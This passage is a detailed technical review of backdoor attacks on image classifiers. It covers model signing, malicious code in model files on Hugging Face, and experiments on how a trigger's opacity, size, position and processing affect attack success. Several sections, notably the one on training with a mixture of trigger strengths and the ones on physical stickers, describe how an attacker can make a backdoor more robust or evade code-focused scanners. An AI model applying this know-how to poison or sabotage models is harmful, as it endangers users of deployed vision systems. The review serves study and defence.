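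Gu and colleagues recommended in 2017 that repositories require signatures, but *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) still found limited use of signed changes on Hugging Face, a site that hosts millions of models. In April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that signs models of any format and size. OpenSSF (2025) released a signing specification that June.

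The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, followed in September with its guidance *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). Liu and Tsai note that NVIDIA already signs models in its NGC catalogue. These measures make it easier to establish where a model came from, but users still have to judge whether to trust its trainer.

### Malicious code and backdoored weights

Many reports of malicious models concern a different danger, program code hidden in the model's files. Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can run code when a user loads the model. This code can steal passwords or take over the computer, and it needs no trigger in an image. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, found a wide range of potentially vulnerable models on Hugging Face. A weight backdoor adds no code and affects only the model's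 answers, so converting a model to a format that stores only weights would remove hidden code but preserve the backdoor.

Hugging Face shows warnings from two outside security companies, Protect AI and JFrog. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied 16,977 models that Protect AI's database had flagged by January 2026. They found references to 3,757 of them in 5,040 public code repositories. They also analysed how 1,156 Python files load such models and found no sign of provenance checks in any of the recurring patterns. A flag doesn't prove an attack, since the flagged model referenced most often is one that Hugging Face uses for testing. YOLO11, an object-detection network, had 100 retrained descendants, the most of any flagged model, so the kind of reuse that BadNets describes is common in computer vision.

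The database's "backdoor" threat category covers hidden changes to a model's architecture. Its other two categories cover malicious code that runs when a model is loaded and unsafe operations that run when it is in use. Poisoned training changes only the values of the weights, so a BadNets-style model would fit none of the three.

The documented cases from 2026 also involve code:

- In May, The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) described an imitation of an OpenAI model that installed data-stealing software on Windows computers. It recorded about 244,000 downloads, though the attackers may have inflated the number.
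- In August, The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) covered three flaws in a library for image-generating models. They let a model repository run code despite a setting meant to prevent it. A version released in May had already fixed them.
- In November, a Russian news report, *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), described five malicious repositories that a researcher had found among 3.27 million on Hugging Face. Some contained malware stored in the model file after the weights.

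None of these is a confirmed weight backdoor in a deployed vision model, and they don't settle whether anyone has ever confirmed one. They are also poor evidence that such backdoors are rare, because a scanner that looks for code would not flag a backdoored classifier, and the classifier's owner might notice only an occasional strange output.

### How tolerance to near-copies changes the risk

An attacker who has implanted a backdoor still has to present the trigger later, often through a camera they don't control. A backdoor for street signs would be almost useless outside the laboratory if it responded only to exact copies of its trigger. If it tolerates near-copies, the attacker can put an ordinary sticky note in roughly the right place. The photographed Post-it suggests that this can work, but the evidence is a single photograph.

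In their theory, Abad and colleagues assume that a backdoor intended for realistic use will survive steps such as compression and resizing, but they did not measure this. Yao and colleagues measured the effect of blurring on their face-recognition model. Blurring reduced the ASR faster than it reduced clean accuracy. But by the time the ASR was below 20%, clean accuracy had fallen from 91.8% to below 65%, so a user could not have relied on a mild blur to stop the attack.

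Tolerance of near-copies also lets people other than the attacker use the backdoor. Anyone who learned that a yellow note fools a particular system could use one without knowing the exact shade or size the attacker used in training.

Ordinary objects might activate a tolerant backdoor by accident, so a model could pass validation and still make regular errors with no attacker present. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10,000 road signs has a sticker or mark inside the activation region. The chance that a validation set of 2,000 signs contains none of them is 0.9999 to the power of 2,000, or about 82%. A system that classifies a million signs a day would encounter about 100 of them daily.

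Accidental activations are a problem for the attacker too, because unexplained errors could lead someone to investigate the model. Yao and colleagues chose a square trigger because they did not expect one to occur naturally in their images. BadNets describes a check for accidental triggers on MNIST but no similar check for the yellow square on street signs, although real signs collect stickers.

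## Experiments that vary the trigger's strength and size

A backdoor's tolerance for a fainter or larger trigger is fairly easy to measure, because the experimenter can change one number and leave everything else alone. Lin and colleagues did this in 2025 for a wide range of triggers, training a series of models, each on a different trigger strength, and testing every model at every strength. In the resulting grid of success rates, each row shows which strengths lie in one model's activation region.

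Most earlier work had found that attacks weaken when the test trigger differs from the training trigger. Li and colleagues, for example, reported in 2020 that attacks with a fixed trigger become less reliable when its position or appearance changes. The grids show that the effect of a mismatch in strength depends heavily on whether the test trigger is stronger or weaker than the training trigger.

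The study covers seven attacks in 13 configurations. Four configurations paste a patch onto the image: a white square with adjustable opacity, or a picture of a bomb, a flower or a Pokémon character with adjustable width. Two blend a picture of Hello Kitty or random noise over the whole image. The others add a wave pattern, reduce the number of colours, compress the image as a JPEG, warp it slightly or apply one of three photo filters.

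The team used MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes) and CelebA (face photographs). They divided CelebA into eight classes by combining three attributes, such as whether the person is smiling. Most of the models were ResNet-18 networks. In the main experiments, the poisoning rate was 10% for CelebA and 5% for the other datasets. The backdoors lowered clean accuracy by less than two points, and faint triggers generally lowered it slightly more than strong ones.

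The attack success rate (ASR) includes images that already belong to the target class, so it is about 10% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 even when the trigger has no effect. The corresponding figure for CelebA is about 28%, probably because the target class is larger than the others, so an ASR of 30% on that dataset means the attack failed.

### Fading a white square

The table shows five of the nine models for the white square on CIFAR-10, with the ASR in percent.

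| Training opacity | Tested at 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13.3 | 16.9 | 19.5 | 21.6 | 22.9 | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| 0.3 | 89.0 | 98.7 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.5 | 42.7 | 92.4 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.7 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 82.4 | 98.7 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 1.0 | 9.9 | 10.3 | 15.7 | 46.5 | 84.4 | 97.0 | 100.0 |

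The bottom row shows the usual case, a backdoor trained on a fully opaque patch. Its ASR is still 97.0% when the square is at 70% opacity, but falls to 84.4% at 60%, 46.5% at 50% and 15.7% at 40%. If test images that already belong to the target class were excluded, the last two figures would be roughly 41% and 6%. A white square at 40% opacity is still easy to see on a dark background, so this backdoor mostly fails at an opacity where a person would still recognise the trigger.

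The model trained at 30% opacity has an ASR of 100% on a fully opaque square and 89.0% on a square at 20% opacity. By contrast, a backdoor trained on a strong square has an ASR of only 10.3% on the 30% square, which is the floor.

This tolerance of stronger triggers doesn't apply to an ordinary patch like the BadNets square, which is already 100% opaque, so any change in its opacity would weaken it. A trigger can be made more opaque than it was in training only if the attacker deliberately trained on a faint one.

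The training trigger can also be too faint. The model trained at 20% opacity barely learned the backdoor and never exceeded 25.9%, even on the opaque square. Raising the poisoning rate to 10% largely solved this, and two ResNet-18 models trained at 20% opacity then reached 97.2% and 99.8% on the opaque square. Abad and colleagues found in their 2023 *SoK* comparison that trigger size influenced the attack more than the poisoning rate did, but for a trigger this faint the poisoning rate matters too.

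Each column of the full grid fixes the test trigger's opacity and varies the training trigger's. For a test square at 0.4 opacity, the ASR is 19.5% after training at 0.2 and 99.8% after training at 0.3. It then falls as the training trigger gets stronger, to 91.3% at 0.6, 53.8% at 0.8 and 15.7% at 1.0. A stronger training trigger is easier to learn, but the resulting backdoor needs a stronger test trigger to activate it.

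### Why stronger triggers usually work

A version of the gradual detector in the earlier stop-sign calculation explains most of this pattern. If a clean image's true class leads the target class by b points and the trigger adds g points per unit of strength s, the label changes when

g · s > b, or s > b/g.

The trigger works on this image at any strength from b/g upward. If the network instead compared the trigger with a stored copy, it would respond best at the training strength, and the trigger would work only within an interval around that strength.

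The training strength determines g. Training doesn't stop as soon as the label on a poisoned image changes, because a more confident answer lowers the loss further. Suppose that it ends when the target class leads by m points at the training strength s₀. Then g · s₀ − b = m, so g = (b + m)/s₀, and the threshold is

s* = b/g = s₀ · b/(b + m).

The threshold is proportional to the training strength. If the target label's lead on poisoned images (m) is equal to the correct label's lead on clean images (b), the threshold is half the training strength. Suppose both leads are 6 points. In a model trained on an opaque square, the target label gains 12 points on the correct label per unit of opacity, so the prediction changes at 50% opacity. In a model trained at 30% opacity, the target label has to gain 40 points per unit to reach the same lead, so the prediction changes at 15%. An opaque square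 therefore adds 40 points in the second model, when 6 would be enough to change the prediction.

The measurements for the white square fit this surprisingly well. When interpolated between the tested opacities, the ASR passes 50% at an opacity of about 0.14 for the model trained at 0.3, 0.21 for the one trained at 0.5, 0.35 for 0.7 and 0.51 for 1.0. For all eight models that learned the backdoor on CIFAR-10, this opacity is between 43% and 52% of the training opacity.

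For a backdoor trained on an opaque square, the earlier calculation gave a crossing point of 30% with a gradual detector and 79% with an abrupt one. ResNet-18's crossing point falls between them, at about 51%.

Lin and colleagues also tested seven other network architectures with the white square. When trained on the opaque square, six of them had a crossing point between 42% and 52%. The seventh, a vision transformer called SimpleViT, still had an ASR of 70.2% at 20% opacity. The paper attributes this to SimpleViT's much larger size.

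Half the training strength is only a rough estimate of the crossing point. For the strongest training triggers on CIFAR-10, the crossing point was about 42% of the training strength for the warp, 64% for the Hello Kitty blend and 66% for the wave pattern. In a separate test on the object-detection network YOLOv5, a Hello Kitty blend used at 30% opacity in training had an ASR of 49.6% at 15% opacity.

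Activations inside the networks also provide some evidence for the mechanism. Lin and colleagues identified the neurons the backdoor depends on and recorded their activations at three test trigger strengths. Stronger triggers produced activations further from those on clean images. The separation was smaller in a model trained on the opaque square than in one trained at 40% opacity, as expected if g falls when s₀ rises. The pattern persisted when the team replaced the networks' usual activation function, which has no upper limit, with one that levels off.

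The paper calls the failure on weaker triggers "overfitting", meaning that the model has adapted too closely to the training trigger. It is more accurate to say that training on a strong trigger sets a high threshold, because a model that had memorised one strength should also fail on stronger triggers, and these models mostly don't.

Shokri Kalisa's master's thesis, *Unmasking the Power of Trigger Intensity in Federated Learning* (2023), had described the same asymmetry in federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the results. In his standard setup, one of 1,000 or more participants was malicious. The attack used a faint square or wave pattern in training and a stronger version at test time, which made the backdoor more effective. Using a weaker version at test time than in training made it less effective.

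Shokri Kalisa explained this with an inequality. If a backdoor neuron computes A(w · s + b), where w is its weight on the trigger, b is a constant and A is the activation function, then a larger s gives a higher output. This requires w to be positive and A to be still rising, so it holds only for neurons that the trigger excites. He also limited the strength of the wave pattern, because a very strong wave changes the picture so much that the model may no longer give the attacker's answer.

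### How reproducible the thresholds are

Near the threshold, a small change in opacity changes the ASR a lot, so individual percentages there can be unreliable. The paper contains two more ResNet-18 grids for the white square on CIFAR-10, both with a 10% poisoning rate. For a model trained on the opaque square and tested at half opacity, one grid gives an ASR of 75.8% and the other 51.3%, although their thresholds are close, at opacities of about 0.45 and 0.50.

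The difference is larger on MNIST. One grid gives 76.8% at half opacity and the other 22.0%, with crossing points of about 0.43 and 0.57. The paper doesn't make clear whether the two experiments used identical settings. The abstract's example of a faded trigger, a square trained at opacity 1.0 and tested at 0.7, has an ASR of 91.6%, compared with 97.0% in the main grid.

This variation is far too small to explain the asymmetry. But showing that a backdoor works at 50% opacity and fails at 45% would require several training runs, and the grids appear to show one model per row.

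### When larger copies fail

Enlarging a patch sometimes breaks the backdoor. Lin and colleagues trained models on CelebA images 128 pixels wide, with patches 8 pixels wide. The table gives the ASR of these models, in percent, when the patch is enlarged.

| Patch | Tested at width 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 98.2 | 99.6 |
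| Bomb | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 72.7 | 34.1 |
| Flower | 99.8 | 99.5 | 37.2 | 31.1 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 29.1 |
| Fan-shaped flower | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.5 | 50.6 | 31.6 | 42.4 |
| White ring | 98.7 | 95.1 | 33.4 | 45.3 | 28.5 | 28.5 | 28.4 |

The Pokémon patch works at every width tested, up to nine times its original area. The flower works at width 10, but its success rate falls to 37.2% at width 12 and reaches its lowest level at slightly larger widths. A person would take the 12-pixel flower for the same picture, so the flower's activation region is much narrower than its set of near-copies.

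Shrinking the patch gives more regular results. For the Pokémon, bomb and flower patches trained at a width of 24 pixels, the ASR passes 50% at a width of 15 to 17 pixels. That is 40% to 48% of the original area, so about half the training strength is again enough if strength is measured by area.

The threshold model can fail for larger patches because it assumes that the trigger keeps the same pattern as it gets stronger. Fading a patch only scales the change it makes to the image, but enlarging it produces a different pattern of changes, which may match the network's weights less well.

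On a strip of grey pixels with brightness 0.5, a trigger of one black pixel followed by one white pixel changes the brightness by −0.5 and +0.5. A detector with weights −1 and +1 on these two pixels adds 1 point when the trigger is at full opacity and half a point when it is at half opacity. Stretching the trigger to twice its length makes it two black pixels followed by two white ones, so both of the detector's pixels are now black and it adds 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 points. Stretching a plain white trigger doesn't cause this problem, because the original two pixels stay white.

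Lin and colleagues similarly suggest that larger triggers fail when they overlap too little with the trigger that formed the backdoor, especially on high-resolution images. To test this, they added the two patches at the bottom of the table, a ring and a fan-shaped flower. Small and large rings share few pixels, and the ring failed at about the same width as the full flower. The fan-shaped flower lasted until width 14, compared with 10 for the full flower.

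These results support the explanation, but there are several reasons to think it is incomplete:

- The network can find patterns in other places. The detector in the example is tied to two pixels, unlike a convolutional filter. The same two weights would add a full point at the boundary between black and white in the middle of the stretched trigger. Lack of overlap matters only to the extent that later layers depend on position.
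- The overlap between rings should not suddenly improve at larger sizes, but a model trained on a 14-pixel ring had an ASR of 34.6% at width 22 and 74.2% at width 24.
- Apparently identical training can give opposite results. The paper reports two CIFAR-10 models trained on a Pokémon patch 3 pixels wide with a 10% poisoning rate. At width 10, one had an ASR of 91.7% and the other 17.8%. The overlap was the same for both.

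The third point is the most serious, because it suggests that the response to enlarged copies depends partly on chance events in training. The contrast between the flower and the Pokémon might therefore not reappear if the experiment were repeated with new models. The bomb fails at about twice the width of the flower, which could reflect the pictures, the training runs or both.

A cleaner test would use a solid white square that grows from a fixed corner. The larger square would contain the smaller one, so if the overlap explanation is right, it should always activate the backdoor. In the main experiments, the team varied only the white square's opacity.

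### Other limits on stronger triggers

Some triggers work less well when they are much stronger than in training, even though their pattern and position stay the same. The Lomo photo filter mixes the original picture with a filtered version in adjustable proportions. On CelebA, a model trained at a strength of 0.2 had an ASR of 99.9% at that strength but 41.6% at full strength. EfficientNet B0, a convolutional network, behaved similarly with the white square. Trained with the square at 20% opacity, it had an ASR of 100% at 40% opacity but 62.0% when the square was fully opaque.

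Overlap can't explain these upper limits, which probably arise because real networks are not linear. A trigger five times as strong as the one in training may affect many neurons unrelated to the backdoor, some of which raise the scores of other classes. The limits were most common in models trained on very faint triggers, for which a full-strength trigger is far stronger than any in the poisoned images.

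Warping produced a more complicated activation region. A CelebA model trained at a warp strength of 0.4 had an ASR of 98.9% when tested at 0.6, 44.4% at 1.0 and 85.4% at 1.6. An ASR threshold of 80% would therefore split the region in two. Lin and colleagues attribute this to periodic elements in the distortion and note that the ASR still tends to rise with strength over a wider range.

Shrinking and fading a trigger together can reduce the attack success rate (ASR) more than their separate effects suggest. One CIFAR-10 experiment used an opaque Pokémon patch 10 pixels wide as the training trigger. The ASR was 83.7% when the patch shrank to 6 pixels, 69.8% when it faded to 70% opacity, and 23.2% with both changes. A sticker seen from farther away and in poor light would look both smaller and fainter, so testing size and opacity separately can make a backdoor look more tolerant than it is.

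### Training on a mixture of strengths

If the training data contain near-copies of the trigger, they specify how the model should respond to them. Lin and colleagues therefore trained models on white squares of two opacities. Half of the poisoned images had a square at 10% opacity and the other half had a more opaque one, with a total poisoning rate of 10%. They then tested each model at ten opacities from 10% to 100% and recorded the lowest and average attack success rate (ASR).

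| Opacities in training | Lowest ASR (%) | Average ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 89.3 | 98.8 |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 79.3 | 97.5 |
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 87.4 | 98.3 |
| 0.7 and 0.1 | 92.8 | 99.1 |
| 0.8 and 0.1 | 84.3 | 97.4 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 81.2 | 97.3 |
| 1.0 and 0.1 | 67.0 | 92.8 |

Models trained on a single opacity do much worse on the faintest square. The paper reports that the highest worst-case ASR among them was 10.6%, no better than the floor. A model trained only on squares at 10% opacity failed to learn the backdoor, with an ASR of at most 16.4% at any strength. Perhaps, when training mixes opacities, the stronger squares help the network learn the pattern and the faint ones then lower its threshold for responding to it.

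The paper's comparison overstates the gain in the average. The paper gives 84.7% as the best average for a model trained at a single opacity, but this leaves out the model trained at 0.3, whose results in the detailed grid average 90.4%. The lowest average among the mixed models is 92.8%, only 2.4 percentage points higher.

The abstract attributes the best worst-case result, 92.77%, to mixing opacities of 1.0 and 0.1. In the results table and the detailed grid, that result comes from mixing 0.7 and 0.1, while 1.0 and 0.1 gave 66.98%. The version that Lin and colleagues published at USENIX Security in August 2025 still has the original claim in its abstract. However, the appendix accompanying their code describes the improvement as at least 66.98% and 92.77% in extreme cases, which agrees with the table. The main finding doesn't depend on this error, but combining the two extremes has a much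 weaker effect than the abstract says.

The table shows no clear trend that would explain why 0.7 works best with 0.1. As the stronger square becomes more opaque, the worst-case ASR falls from 89.3% to 79.3% and then rises again. Results vary between training runs, so the 92.77% may be partly due to chance.

Training on mixed sizes gave less consistent results. With Pokémon patches 3 and 10 pixels wide in the training data, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was at least 80.9% at every width from 2 to 10. With patches 3 and 4 pixels wide, it was only 21.0% at width 10. A mixture seems to work fairly well for sizes between its two extremes, but much larger patches may not work.

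The team also trained a model on three versions of the patch that differed in both size and opacity. This mixing raised the attack success rate of a patch 6 pixels wide and 70% opaque from 23.2% to 90.7%. An attacker can therefore considerably widen the range of patches that activate the backdoor by choosing what to put in the poisoned images. Lin and colleagues found that some combinations of training and test strength also made existing detectors less reliable.

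### Real stickers and plastic sheets

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the asymmetry appears with physical triggers. They trained models on digital triggers and photographed real objects with stickers of different sizes at different distances. For the blended trigger, they used translucent pink plastic sheets of different opacities. According to the paper, the attacks succeeded when the physical trigger was larger or more opaque than the one in training and failed when it was weaker. Success rates were generally lower than with digital images.

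The paper illustrates this with a few example photographs but gives no success rates or number of photographs. We therefore can't tell how much lower the physical success rate was, or how much weaker the trigger had to be before the attack failed. According to the caption, attacks can succeed "only when" the test trigger is stronger than the training trigger. The digital results contradict this as a general rule, since a backdoor trained with an opaque square still worked 97.0% of the time at 70% opacity. The claim might hold for the physical tests if the camera and lighting weakened every trigger, because a sheet with the same nominal opacity as the training trigger would then appear fainter in the network's input.

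The examples from the sticker test also don't show whether a real sticker stops working when it appears too large. The digital flower stopped working when it grew from 10 to 12 pixels, and a sticker grows in the image as the camera moves closer. If a real sticker has a similar upper limit, the backdoor could fail when a car is far from a sign, work as the car approaches, and fail again at close range.

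## Experiments that move, redraw or process the trigger

Some backdoors become much less effective when the trigger moves only a few pixels from its position in the training images. Li and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34, on CIFAR-10 images with a black and grey square of 3 by 3 pixels in the bottom right corner. When they moved the square by two or three pixels at test time, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to below 50%.

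A shift of two or three pixels is less than 10% of the image's width, but it is large relative to the 3×3 square. A sideways shift of two pixels leaves only three of the square's nine pixels within its original area, and a shift of three pixels leaves none. A larger sticker might tolerate a larger shift.

The order of the training steps probably made this backdoor less tolerant of changes to the trigger. Li and colleagues cropped each photograph at random before they added the square, so the cropping never moved the square. An attacker who runs the training can choose that order. A user who unknowingly trains on a poisoned dataset would crop the images after the attacker had added the trigger, which would move the trigger too. The network would then train on near-copies, as the models trained on several opacities did.

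The same study varied the square's brightness. A darker square worked much less well than the original and a brighter one worked as well, which matches the asymmetry in the opacity grids. The study concluded that appearance matters as well as location, and *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) repeats this. The evidence is weak, because brightness is a form of trigger strength and the test didn't include a different shape or arrangement of pixels.

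### Flipped and shrunken images

A user who doesn't know the trigger can't move it separately, but can flip or shrink the whole image before the network classifies it. Li and colleagues tested both methods on three attacks: an opaque black and white square, the same square at 20% opacity, and a label-consistent attack with a symmetrical pattern. When shrinking an image, they made it two or four pixels smaller and placed it at a random position in a black frame of the original size. The table gives the ASR in percent, first for VGG-19 and then for ResNet-34.

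| Test image | Opaque square | Faint square | Symmetrical pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 95.6 / 98.7 |
| Flipped left to right | 1.1 / 0.8 | 0.9 / 0.8 | 95.7 / 98.8 |
| Shrunk by two pixels | 22.7 / 14.9 | 40.8 / 18.2 | 67.1 / 24.2 |
| Shrunk by four pixels | 1.6 / 1.5 | 1.8 / 1.8 | 3.7 / 4.8 |

Flipping moved the opaque square to the bottom left corner, where it had no measurable effect. The attack success rates (ASR) exclude images of the target class, so if errors were spread evenly across classes, ordinary misclassification alone would produce rates of about 1.0% for VGG-19 and 0.7% for ResNet-34. The measured rates are within 0.1 points of these values. The symmetrical pattern looks the same after a flip and kept its ASR.

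The results for shrinking suggest that the square works only in a very small range of positions. If the shrunken image is equally likely to land anywhere in the frame, a two-pixel shrink returns the square to its original corner in one of nine placements, or 11% of the time. The measured rates are higher, at 15% to 23%, so the square may occasionally work one pixel away too. A four-pixel shrink returns it to its corner in one of 25 placements, or 4% of the time, but the measured rates are close to the floor. The square therefore seems to fail even in its original corner, probably because shrinking also blurs it and makes it smaller.

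A displaced square doesn't appear to partly activate the backdoor inside the network either. Li and colleagues traced which parts of each layer contributed most to the prediction for 100 images. After they shrank the triggered images, the network processed them in much the same way as clean ones.

### Why some networks tie the trigger to a place

Convolution alone would not make the trigger's position matter, because a filter that detects the trigger gives the same high output wherever the trigger is. The filter's outputs form a map, and moving the trigger moves the high value to another cell. The effect on the model's prediction depends on how the later layers process the map.

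Suppose the map has four cells and a trigger at the right end produces the values 0, 0, 0 and 5. Suppose also that the true class leads the target class by 6 points.

1. In many older networks, a flattening step lists the cells in a fixed order, and a dense layer (another name for a fully connected layer) gives each cell its own weight. In training, the trigger only ever excites the fourth cell, so lowering the loss on poisoned images raises that cell's weight. If the weight reaches 2, the trigger adds 10 points and the label changes.
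2. If the trigger moves to the left-hand end, the values become 5, 0, 0 and 0. The poisoned images gave the network no reason to raise the first cell's weight. If that weight is still 0, the trigger adds nothing.
3. Global average pooling replaces the whole map with its average, which is 1.25 in both cases. With a weight of 8 on the average, the trigger adds 10 points at either end.

Smaller pooling steps earlier in the network give partial tolerance to shifts. If each cell of the final map covers eight pixels, a trigger that moves by two pixels will often stay in the same cell, but a trigger near the cell's border may cross it after moving one pixel.

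If this account is right, networks with global average pooling should respond to a trigger anywhere in the image. Koffas, Picek and Conti (2022), in *Dynamic Backdoors with Global Average Pooling*, tested this by building each network with and without the pooling layer. They trained on a trigger in one position, tested it in others, and ran every experiment ten times.

The prediction held for a large network that recognised spoken words. The trigger was a short tone at the beginning, middle or end of the recording. The backdoor worked in all three positions when the network had a global average pooling layer, but only in the position used in training when it didn't.

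On CIFAR-10 the prediction mostly failed. The trigger was a random 8-by-8-pixel pattern placed in the upper left corner, the middle or the lower right corner of 100 training images. The attack's success rate reached 90% only when the trigger was in the same position in training and testing. With global average pooling, the success rate for mismatched positions rose to 33% in three cases, and poisoning many more images didn't raise it much.

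Koffas and colleagues suggest that the convolutional layers of deeper networks have already discarded the spatial information, so the pooling layer changes little. But a network without that information would respond to the trigger wherever it was placed, with or without the pooling layer, and this network did not.

A likelier explanation is that the convolutional layers can encode position themselves. Most convolutional networks pad the image with zeros so that filters can work at its edges. A filter near the corner therefore receives different input from one in the middle, and later layers can combine the pattern with its position next to the right-hand edge. If the trigger was always in that corner during training, a detector that requires both fits the data as well as one that requires only the pattern. Global average pooling doesn't remove this dependence on position, because the map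 it averages responds only in the corner. ResNets normally end with global average pooling, and the flipped square still had no effect on ResNet-34.

The position tests on CIFAR-10 used convolutional networks and images 32 pixels wide, so the pixel limits they found may not hold for other networks or larger images. A vision transformer cuts the image into tiles and usually adds a code for each tile's position, so it can link a trigger to a position without a flattening layer.

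### Overfitting and the pooling layer

Koffas and colleagues also concluded that backdoors work better in models that can overfit their training data than in models that generalise well. Their evidence comes mainly from sound and text. In a network that classified film reviews, global average pooling made a five-word trigger about equally effective at the beginning, middle and end of a review, but the success rate stayed below 65%. The success rate reached 85% when the team kept training after the validation loss had started to rise, a standard sign of overfitting.

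The result for a smaller speech network is harder to interpret. With 30 word classes, the version with global average pooling didn't learn the backdoor at all, even when the training and test positions matched. But adding the pooling layer also cut the network from 321,962 parameters to 25,962, so the attack may have failed because the network was too small to learn a rare pattern, not because it generalised well.

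Koffas and colleagues use "overfitting" differently from Lin and colleagues, who applied the word to backdoors that fail on triggers weaker than the training trigger. Koffas and colleagues are concerned with whether the network learns the trigger at all. A network that learns from a few unusual images will pick up a backdoor easily, but that doesn't determine how far the trigger can then move and still work.

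### Shifts, rotations and missing parts in face recognition

In *Trembling triggers*, Pasquini and Böhme (2020) tested a published backdoored network that recognises 2,622 people. Its trigger is a square pattern that the attackers computed from the network and blended into the photograph at 70% strength. Pasquini and Böhme changed only the trigger, whereas Li and colleagues flipped and shrank the whole image. The unchanged trigger had an ASR of 89% on photographs of the 2,622 people and close to 100% on 1,000 photographs of strangers.

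Pasquini and Böhme found that misplacing the trigger or covering part of it weakened the backdoor most. Rotating or shearing the trigger had about the same effect in either direction, shrinking it did more harm than enlarging it, and changing its sharpness made almost no difference. They call the backdoor somewhat robust because they found no imperceptible change that lowered the attack success rate below 50%. This is a weak test of tolerance, since many near-copies differ visibly from the original. A printed trigger that eight volunteers held up to a webcam gave similar success rates.

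The 50% mark is also less demanding than it looks. In every test, the share of faces recognised correctly and the share assigned to the target added up to nearly 100%, so almost every misidentified face was assigned to the target. With no trigger, the network recognised 75% of faces, so its ASR must have been about 25%, compared with 0.04% for random guessing among 2,622 people. The unchanged trigger raises ASR about 64 points above that baseline, while a damaged trigger at the 50% mark raises it by only 25.

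A second network, which estimated people's ages, had an even higher minimum ASR. The ASR was under 85% with the unchanged trigger and never fell below 40%, even when Pasquini and Böhme removed the trigger. An activation region with a threshold of 40% would therefore include every setting they tested.

In the face-recognition test, some shifts made the trigger more effective. The ASR rose when the square moved towards the centre of the image, perhaps because it covered more of the face and so weakened the evidence for the true identity. This did not happen with the age network. In face recognition, the ASR also peaked whenever the shift was a multiple of eight pixels, so an eight-pixel shift could work better than a slightly smaller one.

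Pasquini and Böhme suspected that the peaks came from JPEG compression, which divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. But when they left out the compression after adding the trigger, the ASR generally changed by no more than about one point, so compression probably wasn't the cause. Pooling inside the network could have caused the peaks. If three pooling layers each halve the width and height of the feature map, one cell of the result corresponds to eight pixels in each direction. An eight-pixel shift then moves the same values by exactly one cell, while a four-pixel shift spreads the pattern differently across the cells. In that case, the activation region would have several separate peaks along the position axis, and testing only a few shifts could miss them.

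The tests with missing parts show that the network relied more on some parts of the square than on others. Covering the inner part or the upper left lowered the success rate much more than removing the same number of pixels at random, while covering the outer part or the bottom right lowered it only as much as random removal. Two stickers with the same amount torn off could therefore look equally similar to the original but have very different success rates. In the age network, the location of the missing part hardly mattered.

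### Noise, colour changes and blurring

Random noise changes every pixel but leaves the trigger in place. Li and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 20 (on a brightness scale from 0 to 255) to test images for ResNet-34. Clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 36.4%, but the opaque square's ASR stayed at 100% and the faint square's was still 99.5%.

The network still classified more than a third of the noisy images correctly when they had no trigger, so general confusion can't explain these rates. The trigger probably survives because it is simple and has high contrast. The noise is about 8% of the difference between black and white, and much of it cancels out over several pixels. It more easily hides the fine textures that distinguish a cat from a dog. The noise also weakens the evidence for the true class, which makes it easier for the trigger to change the prediction.

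Even the strongest colour changes barely lowered the ASR of the two squares. The lowest rate was 98.4%, for the faint square with altered brightness. But shifting an image's hue or saturation leaves pure black and white unchanged, so those shifts didn't recolour the opaque square. The tests with that square therefore provide no evidence on how a backdoor trained on a yellow note would respond to a pink one.

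Blurring and noise removal are more harmful to the trigger because they mix a small patch with its surroundings or erase it. Blurring weakened the face-recognition backdoor of Yao and colleagues. Li and colleagues tried an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It cut the opaque square's ASR to between 2% and 3%, but also lowered clean accuracy by about six points.

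In tests, the face-recognition backdoor worked about as well with JPEG compression as without it. The standard quality setting of 75 may have been too mild to damage a large square trigger.

### Random changes in the poisoned images

Training on images with displaced triggers widens the range of positions in which a trigger works. Li and colleagues trained new models on poisoned images that they had randomly flipped and shrunk by up to four pixels. The opaque square then had an ASR of 100% in every condition in the table, including on flipped images, where its ASR had previously been about 1%. The faint square's ASR was at least 98.7% in every condition.

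The black frame around a shrunken image could itself have become a trigger, which would have made these results meaningless. To rule this out, the team flipped and shrank the clean training images in the same way, so black frames appeared with every label and no longer indicated the target class.

With the extra tolerance, the symmetrical pattern's ASR on unchanged images in VGG-19 fell from 95.6% to 86.0%, although its ASR on images shrunk by four pixels rose from 3.7% to 90.9%. Li and colleagues attribute the drop on unchanged images to the smaller number of poisoned images in this attack, since the network has to learn more versions of the trigger from the same few examples.

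The wider region ends close to the edge of the training range. The ASR dropped steeply when the team shrank test images by more than four pixels. In models trained on a smaller range, the ASR after a four-pixel shrink rose from near zero to almost 100% as the training range approached four pixels. The limit on shrinking therefore follows the training range much more closely than the limit on opacity does, since a trigger at half its training opacity often works.

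### A new trigger position compared with a moved trigger

Abad and colleagues also found in their 2023 comparison that a trigger's position and colour affect whether a network can learn it. They didn't move triggers between training and testing, so their results don't show how a trained network responds to a moved trigger. A model trained on a patch in the middle might still respond to one in a corner, even if another model trained on the corner patch failed to learn the backdoor.

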